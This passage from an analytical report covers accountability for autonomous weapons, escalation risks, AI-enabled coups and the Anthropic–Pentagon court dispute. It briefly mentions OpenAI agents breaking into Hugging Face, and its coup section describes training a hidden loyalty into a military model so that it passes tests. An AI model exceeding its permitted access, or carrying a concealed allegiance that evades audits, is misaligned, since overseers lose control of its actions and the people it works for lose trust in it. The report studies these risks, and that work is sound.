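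That search may lead to several people, each with a small share of the fault. Himmelreich cites earlier work, including some by Robillard, that treats responsibility as shared. Sparrow's list of candidates is too short because it leaves out the officials who bought the weapon, the testers who passed it and the ministers who set the policy. The danger in practice is that the blame falls on whoever was closest to the event. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) uses the researcher Madeleine Elish's term for such a person, a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs a collision. The Patriot crew in 2003 could easily have become one if the British inquiry had looked no further than the people who fired.

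Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever the weapon does. A general who had agreed to this would have a strong reason to demand good tests, and the victims' relatives would know who was responsible. However, agreeing to take the blame does not make anyone guilty of something they could not have foreseen, so the arrangement is better suited to resignations and compensation than to prison sentences.

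Few people claim that the machine itself can be held responsible for a death. Sparrow argues that punishment requires an offender who can suffer, and that a machine able to suffer in the relevant sense would have moral claims of its own, which would defeat the purpose of sending it to war instead of a soldier. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* examines Sparrow's objection to punishing machines at length, but governments have settled the matter for practical purposes. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) recounts that the parties to the UN weapons convention agree that people must remain responsible because they can't transfer accountability to a machine.

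The argument therefore shows a problem with using an autonomous weapon when nobody in the chain knows the risk, because each person then has an honest excuse. It does not establish that every use of such a weapon is wrong.

### What a prosecutor would have to prove

Criminal liability depends on the accused person's state of mind. In *War Torts*, Crootof (2016) warns that an autonomous weapon could sink a cruise ship or shoot down an airliner without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly, leaving nobody criminally liable. War crimes require "willful" conduct, which Crootof explains as intent or recklessness, depending on the violation. Recklessness means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk. The International Criminal Court usually applies a stricter rule, under which the accused must have meant to cause the result or known that it would follow in the ordinary course of events.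 Knowing of a 5 per cent chance would probably not be enough.

Autonomy does not protect an officer who deliberately sets a drone to attack buses. But it makes mistakes harder to prosecute, because the last human decision may come long before the strike. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) points out that this delay lets a commander deny knowing what the system went on to do. A prosecutor would have to prove what the commander knew at launch.

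*Command responsibility* makes superiors liable for a subordinate's crime they did not order if they knew or should have known of it and failed to prevent or punish it. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) argues that the doctrine can never apply to a fully autonomous weapon, because a robot has no criminal intent and so commits no crime. That is probably right if the robot is the only subordinate. But if a drone crew recklessly keeps launching a model it knows is faulty, the crew may commit a crime, and a colonel who ignores the reports could be liable for that crime.

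### Claims against states and manufacturers

A state is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces even if no individual has been convicted. *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (Pacholska, 2022) concludes that military AI may complicate individual responsibility but raises no unique issues under the law of state responsibility.

The victims may still receive nothing. The state owes reparation only if it broke international law, and an honest mistake made after all feasible precautions may not be a violation. The claim also usually belongs to the victims' government, which needs a court with jurisdiction. After the *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice. The two countries settled in 1996, and the United States agreed to pay the families $61.8 million without accepting legal liability.

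Relatives might sue the manufacturer instead. In the United States, they would run into the *government contractor defence*, which comes from the death of a Marine helicopter pilot, David Boyle, in 1983. Arnold & Porter's *Covering the Contractors* (2017) recounts that he survived a crash into the sea but could not get out, and drowned. His father sued the manufacturer over the design of the escape hatch and won before a jury, but lost on appeal. The US Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988) then set out when a maker of military equipment escapes liability for a design defect. According to the US Supreme Court, three conditions must hold:

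- the government approved reasonably precise specifications
- the equipment conformed to them
- the supplier warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not

It is unclear how these conditions apply to a neural network. An army can specify that a detector must find 95 per cent of troop carriers, but nobody writes a specification for millions of parameters, and a court might decide that an accuracy target is not precise enough. The duty to warn covers only known dangers, so a supplier that never looked for a weakness does not have to warn anyone about it. As LSU Law notes, the defence also applies only where state law and federal policy are in "significant conflict", which gives courts some room to refuse it.

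Foreign victims face further obstacles. Families of the airliner's passengers also sued the American government and companies that worked on the ship's combat system. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in 1992 because American law bars claims over combat activities in wartime.

Crootof proposes holding the state liable. She argues that autonomous weapons call for a law of "war torts", just as factories and railways led courts to develop modern accident law. A tort is a wrong for which the remedy is usually money, and *War Torts* defines a war tort as a serious violation of the law of war that gives rise to state responsibility. Nobody would have to prove that a particular officer was reckless, and prosecutors could still pursue officers who were.

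This would not help people harmed by a lawful attack. In a later article, Crootof (2022) calls this an accountability gap built into the law of armed conflict, because no one is liable for lawful but unintended harm, however many civilians suffer. She proposes an international system in which states would pay for that harm too.

Under the wider version, families would not need to win an argument about precautions when the army holds the evidence. The attacker would also have to pay for each wrongful attack. But states would have to consent to this version, and a rich army might treat the payments as a routine expense. Money also would not give relatives the explanation that Sparrow thinks they deserve.

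### What a frontier model adds

Sparrow wrote about "the programmer", but a weapon based on a large general-purpose model has several. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) separates the companies that create a model from those that host it and those that select and combine it with other software. A foundation model, which others adapt to many tasks, often gets further training on a small amount of specialised data. The same study notes that people outside the supplier may be unable to tell which parts of a product engineers trained and which they wrote by hand. An investigator would need to know this before deciding whose error to look for.

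Such a model may also do things that nobody in the chain programmed or wanted, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. This is closer to what Matthias and Sparrow had in mind than any truck detector is. But developers have known for some time that large models behave unexpectedly, so Himmelreich's reply also applies to a company that supplies one for armed use without separate limits on what it can do.

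Responsibility is harder to assign when a system changes after it has been approved. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) warns that a supplier can alter an armed force's practical choices by changing its policies, updating its model or withdrawing it. Officers may believe they are using the system their testers approved when its behaviour has changed. Simmons-Edler and colleagues add that a model's performance can also drift after deployment in ways its operators cannot detect. According to *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), there is no international consensus on the legal status of language models in armed conflict, so the law offers little specific guidance.

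### A bus on an evacuation road

Suppose a developer licenses a large model that can describe images. An integrator, the company that assembles a drone's software, trains a small model to imitate it and to recognise military vehicles. The army tests and approves this small model as version 1.

Two months later the enemy starts covering its troop carriers with tarpaulins. The integrator retrains the model on 400 pictures of covered carriers and sends out version 2. It tests this version on pictures of 200 buses, none of them carrying luggage under a tarpaulin, and gets no false alarms. The army installs the update after confirming that it runs, and tells its crews that the false-alarm rate for buses is below 1.5 per cent.

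A commander sends a drone to search a road for troop carriers, and jamming cuts the link. Families are fleeing along the road, and one bus has their belongings on the roof under a tarpaulin. Version 2 scores the bus 0.91 as a troop carrier, above the firing threshold of 0.85, so the drone attacks and kills 14 passengers.

| Party | What it knew | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Base-model developer | Its model can latch on to surface features such as fabric; a customer was using it to recognise vehicles | Warned customers of the weakness, or refused use in weapons |
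| Integrator | Every new training picture with a tarpaulin showed a carrier; no test picture showed a covered bus | Added covered buses, and compared the errors of the two versions |
| Armed force | It had tested version 1 but was flying version 2; civilians were leaving by that road | Repeated its tests, kept version 1 in use, or closed the road to autonomous attacks |
| Commander | The quoted error rate, and that about 30 buses would pass during the search | Searched another road, or waited until a link was available |

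The quoted rate comes from the rule of three (3 ÷ 200 = 1.5 per cent) and was less reassuring than it sounded. At that rate, the chance of at least one false alarm among 30 buses would be:

1 − 0.985³⁰ ≈ 36 per cent

The test included no covered buses, so the rate for them could have been far higher. Of the four parties, the armed force probably carries the most responsibility, because only it knew both that the software had changed and that civilians were using the road. The integrator was careless. The commander should have questioned a search past 30 buses, though officers should not have to work out statistics that their own testers could have given them. The developer had the least influence on the outcome.

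A criminal conviction seems unlikely, since nobody meant to hit a bus and perhaps nobody realised how high the risk was. The state probably failed to take feasible precautions and would owe reparation. The integrator could say that it knew of no danger to report, but the government had approved specifications for version 1, and it is doubtful that they cover version 2. In an opinion by Judge Newman, a federal appeals court allowed the contractor defence in a similar case about hardware, where the government had bought replacement parts knowing of their design defect. On that reasoning, the supplier might be protected if the army installed the update knowing about the problem with covered buses.

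Small changes to the facts would shift responsibility, even with the same harm. If an engineer at the integrator had noticed the problem and a manager had kept it from the army, the company would lose the contractor defence. If the commander had read the engineer's warning and launched anyway, a prosecutor could argue recklessness. If the tests had included hundreds of covered buses and the drone had been misled by a reflection no reasonable tester would have thought of, this could be the kind of accident Simpson and Müller describe.

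### The records an inquiry needs

To tell these cases apart, investigators would need:

- the exact model version, to establish whether the drone was running version 1 or 2
- the target profile and the firing threshold, which record what the crew told the drone to attack and how high a score it required
- the sensor data, especially the last camera images before the attack
- the log of positions, scores, commands and link failures
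- test reports, warnings and briefings, which show what people knew before launch

With the model and the images, investigators could rerun the decision. They could, for example, edit the tarpaulin out of the picture of the bus and see whether the score fell from 0.91 to 0.30. Nobody can rerun an exhausted gunner's decision. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from DKI APCSS, a Pentagon institute in Hawaii, argues that decisions can be easier to trace with AI than with people, whose judgement under stress has always been opaque. On this view, an audit trail provides the evidence for holding a commander to account. This is plausible for headquarters software, which can store every recommendation it makes.

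A one-way attack drone destroys its records when its warhead explodes. Crash-proof recorders like those on airliners weigh several kilograms, which is too much for many small drones. The drone could transmit its last images, which might take only a couple of megabytes, but jamming would block the transmission. Any parts that survive land in enemy territory. Investigators could read the Zaporizhzhia module only because nobody had encrypted it, and an army that expects to lose drones has good reason to encrypt them.

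However, most of the evidence can be kept off the drone. Before each launch, an army can store copies of the model, the target profile, the settings and the commander's briefing at very little cost. Only the images and the flight log would then be at risk.

Secrecy may be the greater obstacle. An army has good reason to hide a target profile from its enemies, and a supplier will want to protect its parameters as a trade secret. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* notes that a state could meet every evidentiary requirement of international law internally and still disclose nothing to its legislature or public. The Pentagon's investigation of the Minab school strike shows how long even a finished inquiry can go unpublished.

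Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* calls for international rules on incident reporting and forensic investigation, with authority to examine attacks. A state that refused to sign a treaty could still let a security-cleared domestic body see the records, as many democracies already do for intelligence. That body could publish its conclusions without revealing the model's parameters. Britain published the causes of the Tornado's loss within about 14 months, while the Patriot was still in service.

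## Could autonomous weapons make war or the seizure of power easier?

Autonomous weapons could change how often states fight and how many people a ruler needs to use force. Researchers worry that two autonomous forces could escalate a clash before any leader can stop it, that governments will go to war more readily when fewer of their own soldiers are at risk, and that a small group could seize power without soldiers' help. The evidence for these effects is weaker than the evidence about individual weapons. It consists of some history, a few wargames and a lot of reasoning about machines that don't exist yet.

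### Escalation at machine speed

The usual comparison is with the stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. An American fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts on a share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-frequency trading programs bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. In one 14-second stretch they traded 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The extra volume made the first program sell faster, and buyers withdrew. American shares lost about a trillion dollars within minutes. The futures exchange's automatic safeguard halted trading for five seconds, and prices then began to recover.

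Each program followed a rule that made sense to its owner, and the crash came from how those rules interacted. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes the fear of a military equivalent, or "flash war".

Suppose armed drone boats patrol both sides of a sea border, with 200 missiles between them, and one boat fires by mistake. If the software on each side answers every missile with r missiles on average, the total fired after n rounds is:

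total = (rⁿ − 1) ÷ (r − 1)

When each side answers with 1.5 times the fire it receives (r = 1.5), the boats run out of missiles in the twelfth round. When r is 0.8, the exchange dies out after about five missiles. If the two sides use different ratios, whether the exchange grows depends on the product of the ratios. A side that answers with half of what it receives can stop the exchange from growing even if its rival answers with one and a half times as much, because 0.5 × 1.5 is less than 1, but the restrained side may lose more boats.

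Like rival traders, rival armies don't show each other their software, so nobody can test how the two programs will interact. But missiles take time to reach their targets. At 300 metres a second, all twelve rounds would take 24 seconds if the boats were 600 metres apart. At 30 kilometres, they would take 20 minutes, which gives an officer time to order a ceasefire, provided the boats can receive it. Reloading would take even longer.

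War is more dangerous than trading in other ways. It has no equivalent of a stock exchange that can halt both sides. The stock exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 of the most extreme trades that day, but nobody can undo a death. Low prices also attract buyers, which can help stop a crash, whereas coming under fire seldom makes an army less willing to shoot.

After a 24-second battle, both governments would still have to decide whether to go to war, though they might be angry and might not know which side's software had fired first. There is no public record of two autonomous forces escalating in this way, so the evidence comes from games.

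### What the wargames found

In a wargame, players act out a crisis, and a control team or a set of rules determines what happens. RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a game in which players had autonomous systems, and the speed of those systems led to unintended escalation. Players also signaled resolve by changing how much autonomy their systems had. This is worrying because a leader who makes a threat by giving machines more control has less control left if the threat fails.

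RAND calls its study exploratory, and it draws on a single game. People also have to decide how the machines in such a game behave, so the result shows that people can imagine a plausible path to unintended escalation, but not how often real weapons would follow it.

The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes a more recent wargame about a crisis over Taiwan, in which a team playing China faced two versions of the US National Security Council, one made up of people and the other run by AI. The Chinese team backed down when it faced the people, but when it faced the AI, which had signalled that its goal was to minimise confrontation, it attacked the islands of Kinmen and Matsu in preparation for an invasion of Taiwan. The AI's caution may have encouraged the attack, which is the reverse of the fear that AI would escalate a crisis into a flash war. However, the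 institute notes that several factors may have influenced the Chinese team, and the AI sometimes did not answer questions.

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had language models play two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. The models avoided war, even after one state received extra tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only in a third version, where that state had instructions to resolve the dispute on its own terms. The two analysts, from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had expected escalation because the researcher Kenneth Payne had found tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of his simulations.

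The models' goals may therefore matter more than any general tendency to escalate. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Unlike Payne's models, theirs could describe any move in their own words instead of choosing from a menu, and at first they had no assigned goal. League and Dawson say they don't know which difference mattered, and propose a few hundred runs with one fixed model to find out.

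Even a thousand runs would not show that the model behaves as a government would. In an essay for War on the Rocks, Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie call it a "category error" to treat games played only by language models as wargaming. League and Dawson disagree because they expect AI to take part in real decisions, but they too want comparisons with human play. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) made this comparison using 107 national security experts and a fictional crisis between the United States and China.

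For boats that exchange missiles in seconds, RAND's game is more relevant than any game with language models.

A simple precaution is to agree on how uncrewed craft should behave when they meet. In a tabletop game run by the Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution, expert players concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for such craft even if China refuses or breaks them (Breaking Defense, 2024). The drone-boat arithmetic supports this for accidents, since one side's restraint can be enough to end an exchange. The Taiwan game is a reason not to extend that restraint to deliberate attacks.

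### When few of the attacker's soldiers are at risk

Wars that leaders choose may be a larger danger than wars that start by accident. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* that autonomous weapons could make wars more frequent, even if the weapons kill no more civilians than human soldiers do.

When machines replace soldiers, fewer people die on the attacker's side. Voters and soldiers' families then have less reason to object, so a government can start a war it would otherwise have avoided, including one against a weaker state. Between equally strong states, Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect more low-intensity conflicts, any of which could grow into a larger war. They also warn that a weak state unable to inflict casualties on the battlefield may turn to terrorism or assassination. With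 fewer people at the scene, journalists and even the attacker's own leaders may learn less about what happened.

Autonomous weapons could make war or the seizure of power easier even without superhuman AI. An army needs only machines that can replace soldiers at useful tasks, and most of the necessary driving and recognition software already exists. Better software would strengthen the effect, even if it also reduced civilian deaths, because the army could keep more of its soldiers at home.

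More wars can outweigh the lives saved in each one. If machines cut the deaths per war by a fraction f, total deaths rise once the number of wars grows by more than this factor:

1 ÷ (1 − f)

In a lopsided war, the attacker's soldiers might make up 5 per cent of the dead. Sparing all of them would reduce deaths per war by 5 per cent, but an increase of just over 5 per cent in the number of such wars would offset that reduction.

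The paper offers an argument and no new data, but history gives it some support. In 2011 the Obama administration continued bombing Libya beyond the 60 days that American law allows for "hostilities" without Congress's approval. It argued that it did not need approval, partly because American forces faced little risk of casualties. The campaign used crewed aircraft and remotely piloted drones, so autonomous weapons would extend an existing trend. But Russia has continued its war in Ukraine despite enormous losses, which is evidence against a general rule that casualties restrain leaders. Casualties may restrain leaders much less where voters can't remove them from office.

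Autonomous weapons also help defenders. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that drones have been key to defending Ukraine and would probably be key to defending Taiwan. Invaders who expect to meet thousands of cheap drones may decide not to attack, and if they invade anyway, the defending country loses fewer people. However, RAND's game suggested that crewed forces may deter attacks better than uncrewed ones. One likely reason is that killing an ally's soldiers risks a much larger war than destroying its machines.

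Past incidents don't settle whether uncrewed craft make conflict more or less likely. CNA's *Impact of Unmanned Systems to Escalation Dynamics* concludes that states may be more willing to escalate when none of their own people are at risk, and that there is no agreement on how serious an attack on an uncrewed craft is. In 2016 China seized an American underwater drone, calling it a hazard to navigation. The United States called the seizure unlawful, and China returned the drone within days. In 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing about 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. The absence of a crew helped to end that crisis, but it may also have made Iran more willing to fire.

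The argument that fewer casualties make war politically easier is most convincing when a strong democracy attacks a weak state, because fear of losing its own soldiers is one of the few restraints on it. Between states with similar arsenals, cheaper defence could offset cheaper attack, but nobody has measured which effect is larger. Simmons-Edler and colleagues want armies to keep a substantial human presence wherever autonomous weapons fight. This would preserve the restraint by deliberately leaving soldiers in danger, which would be hard to justify to their families.

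### Soldiers who refuse

A ruler who wants to use force at home has so far needed soldiers who will obey. In August 1991, when Soviet hardliners tried to seize power, members of the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Refusal doesn't always stop the use of force. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, but other units carried out the order, and he went to prison.

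Amodei fears that autonomous weapons will remove this check. His main concern is that there will be too few "fingers on the button", so one person or a handful could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he argues that trained people are more likely than automated drones to object to an unlawful order. He concedes that such a drone army sounds like science fiction today. He lists democratic governments and AI companies, as well as autocracies, among those who might abuse AI.

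The check could weaken long before an army is fully automated. Suppose a plotter needs ten units, and each commander independently has an 80 per cent chance of obeying. The chance that all ten obey is:

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11 per cent

If autonomous weapons that always obey replace eight of the units, the chance rises to 64 per cent (0.8²). These figures only illustrate the trend, because real commanders watch one another and often join whichever side seems to be winning. Swarms also reduce the number of people needed, even when people still give the orders. Flying 10,000 remotely piloted drones at once takes 10,000 pilots, but if one soldier can direct 200, as Chinese state television has claimed, 50 soldiers are enough.

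Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) points out that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when these could keep other forces from intervening, so a plotter would not need to control the whole army.

| Route | What the plotter does | A safeguard that could help |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed command structure | Has military AI built to obey one leader, even against the law | A rule that no one person may direct enough systems for a coup |
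| Secret loyalty | Trains a hidden allegiance into a model that then passes the army's tests | Independent audits of the model, its training data and its code |
| Hacking | Seizes or disables many systems at once | Buying AI from several independent suppliers |
| Secret build-up | Uses advanced AI to design and produce a private force | Government oversight of AI companies and their use of computing power |

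The first three routes require an army that already relies heavily on autonomous weapons. All four assume AI far more capable than today's, as Forethought acknowledges. Nobody is known to have carried out a coup with autonomous weapons. History supports the premise that soldiers' refusal can matter, but the rest of the argument is conjecture.

### Mechanics, rivals and off switches

Drones still need people to charge, arm, repair and transport them, and these people can refuse too. That is a strong reason to doubt that anyone could rule through drones for long, at least until robots can do the maintenance. It is a weaker reason to doubt that a two-day coup could succeed, because the plotters could use drones that crews had already armed for another purpose. A mechanic who loads a battery may also not know where the drone will go, whereas a soldier facing a crowd can see whom the order would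 kill.

Other military units, the police or a second fleet with different software could also resist an attempt to seize power, and nets and jammers stop many of today's drones. Amodei argues, however, that only a defender with comparable AI could keep up with AI much more powerful than today's. He also doubts that nuclear weapons would reliably deter a foreign conqueror with such AI, because the AI might find ways to locate submarines or blind the satellites that detect launches. He presents these as possibilities, and there is little evidence either way.

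Technical safeguards could restore some of the protection that comes from needing soldiers' consent. Amodei suggests giving a court or a legal review panel an "off switch" for autonomous weapons, training the weapons to respond to legitimate oversight, or both. He would also ban their domestic use. The training would be difficult because, as Forethought notes, authorities disagree about what is legal during a constitutional crisis, and a plotter could have AI draft a persuasive legal case for a coup. A head of state might also remove the safeguards before using the weapons.

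A radio-controlled off switch doesn't work if the radio link is lost. Engineers could instead make the weapons stop working unless the court renews a code every week. But then an enemy who cut off the court could disable all the weapons within days. Generals would probably demand a way to override the code, which someone plotting to seize power could also use.

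## May an AI developer forbid the use of its model in weapons?

A supplier might also check armed force by refusing to sell AI for certain uses. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, tried this with the Pentagon, which responded by excluding the company from its supply chain. American law lets a company propose such conditions, and the lawsuits are about how far the government may go in response. They don't settle what a condition achieves once the army has the model.

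### From a $200 million agreement to a blacklist

The fullest public account of the dispute is *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a 59-page ruling by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. With these limits in place, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

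In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put similar wording in every contract to buy AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, spent three months exchanging drafts with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering.

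Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called the company's concerns "understandable" and gave it three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Together, the threats treated Claude as both dangerous and essential. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

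The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving some up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He announced that no firm doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. A day later American forces attacked Iran, using target lists from Maven, which relied partly on Claude.

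On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, 10 U.S.C. 3252 and 41 U.S.C. 4713. Congress wrote both mainly to stop tampering with the technology the government buys. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. No deal followed, and on 9 March Anthropic sued in San Francisco over the first designation and in Washington over the second.

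### What Anthropic claims about reliability

Anthropic does not say that autonomous weapons are always wrong. Amodei wrote in his statement of 26 February that fully autonomous weapons may prove critical for national defence, but that today's frontier models are not reliable enough to power them. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to improve their reliability. He had written to Michael in an earlier email, quoted by Lin, that the proposed limits came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave", including how they fail.

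The claim therefore applies to a type of product at a particular time, and it could stop being true if a better model is built. It doesn't apply to the small recognition network on a drone or to terminal guidance.

Amodei's statement does not specify an error rate at which a model would be reliable enough, so the Pentagon could not know what test a model would have to pass for the restriction to be lifted. But nobody has published evidence that a frontier model in a weapon would make wrongful attacks rarely enough. A cautious manufacturer can reasonably refuse this use for lack of such evidence, without proving that its product would fail.

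Anthropic also has reasons for its limits that better test results would not remove. It told the court that dropping the limits would contradict its values. Amodei fears that a handful of people could command a drone army, and that fear would grow if the drones became more reliable. The company's objection to mass surveillance is mostly about rights. It argued that AI allows forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, although it also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

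### Commanders, voters and suppliers

The Pentagon's best argument is that commanders cannot depend on a tool that its supplier may limit. Units train and plan around their software, and they can't replace it halfway through an operation. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told the department, at a meeting in December 2025, to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. A gun crew with 12.5 seconds to stop a drone attack would not have time to call the company.

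Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that, according to press accounts in the court record, the operation was the 3 January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and Lin found no evidence that the company had tried to stop it. But an officer who heard about the executive's question might wonder whether Anthropic would object to a future operation.

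The Pentagon's second argument is about democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president who misuses force, but not a company's chief executive. Congress and the courts decide what is lawful, and if every supplier added its own conditions, the rules for an operation would depend on whose software a unit was using. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. In Thayer (2026), *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, he objects to a company remaining a supplier while reserving control over lawful military uses.

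Anthropic's supporters can reply that a maker knows its product's limits and may decline to sell it for a use it considers unsafe, which leaves the government free to use another product. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch. The restriction on weapons might also have barely limited the Pentagon at the time. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* quotes a Pentagon spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying in February that the department did not want AI weapons "that operate without human involvement". However, the Pentagon foresees completely autonomous systems in the targeting doctrine it approved two months later, so it may have wanted to keep that option open.

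This reply has two weaknesses. First, the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before using it, without Anthropic's supervision, so the Pentagon may know more than Anthropic about how Claude performs on military tasks. Second, the Pentagon can buy elsewhere only if another developer is willing to sell. If every leading developer refused, a few companies would decide what the armed forces could do with frontier AI.

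A limit that both sides know in advance is easier to work with than one that appears during an operation. Commanders already plan around a missile's range or a helicopter's maximum load. A contract could meet much of the Pentagon's concern by fixing the model version, requiring long notice of any change and ruling out case-by-case permission. These terms would protect commanders from surprises, but they would not settle who should set the limits.

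### Why both rulings could stand

On 27 August 2026, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled against Anthropic by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

| | Lin in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
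| Law | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Whose interference counts | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the person might do | Sabotage, add malicious functions or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, add unwanted functions or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
| Does motive matter? | Yes | No |
| Did the government punish speech? | Yes | No |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld |

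The two courts largely agreed on the technology. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence that it can't access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. In Lin's court, the government stopped relying on Michael's warning and argued instead that the company might secretly corrupt a future version.

Lin found no basis for expecting this. She read section 3252 as a law against covert sabotage, but Anthropic had stated its conditions openly. She also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps. Nothing in the record showed that he had seriously considered milder measures. The risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract, although the rules required it to come from the under secretary for intelligence. Government lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no statutory authority to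 bar military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

The D.C. Circuit applied the broader law, which covers the risk that any person may manipulate a product so as to deny its function. The court reasoned that whenever Anthropic trains a new version of Claude, it shapes what the model will do, and that the Pentagon will need new versions because it can't use AI that stays "trapped in amber". The company's good intentions don't help it, the court said, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

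At the hearing in May, Katsas and Rao had suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's lack of trust in the supplier might be enough to justify the decision, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Anthropic also cites AI's unpredictability as its argument for keeping Claude out of weapons. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". Both sides therefore fear that the model will fail in action, but Anthropic worries mainly that it will attack wrongly and the Pentagon mainly that it will do nothing.

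Henderson thought "manipulate" should take its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage", and so cover only deceptive and subversive acts. She warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Her warning is credible because all developers shape their models through training, and the government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings are opaque.

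Both rulings can stand because they apply different definitions, and Congress gave the D.C. Circuit sole authority over challenges under section 4713. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that Lin's injunction still blocks the first designation, but the Pentagon may use section 4713 to order Anthropic's products removed from its own contracts. The injunction also covers Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

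The rulings are harder to reconcile on why Hegseth acted. Lin concluded that he wanted to make a public example of a critic, while the D.C. Circuit concluded that he excluded Anthropic because it rejected an essential contract term. Michael's four-page memo supports both accounts. He wrote that the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on its terms, and rose further when the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press.

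The agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, but Anthropic estimated that the full set of sanctions would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times as much. Whichever account is right, few suppliers would insist on a safety condition if it cost them that much, though Lin's injunction has so far prevented much of the loss.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raises no legal question of broad significance. The request was still pending on 20 November. In *The D.C.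 Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant it because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, but three cases are weak evidence for a forecast.

### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic. It agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes. The part of the contract it published bars the Pentagon from using the models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control.

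OpenAI's clause is weaker than Anthropic's condition because it forbids only what another rule already forbids. Pentagon policy, for example, does not require a person to approve each strike. OpenAI says the contract refers to the policies in force when it signed, so a looser policy later would not loosen the clause.

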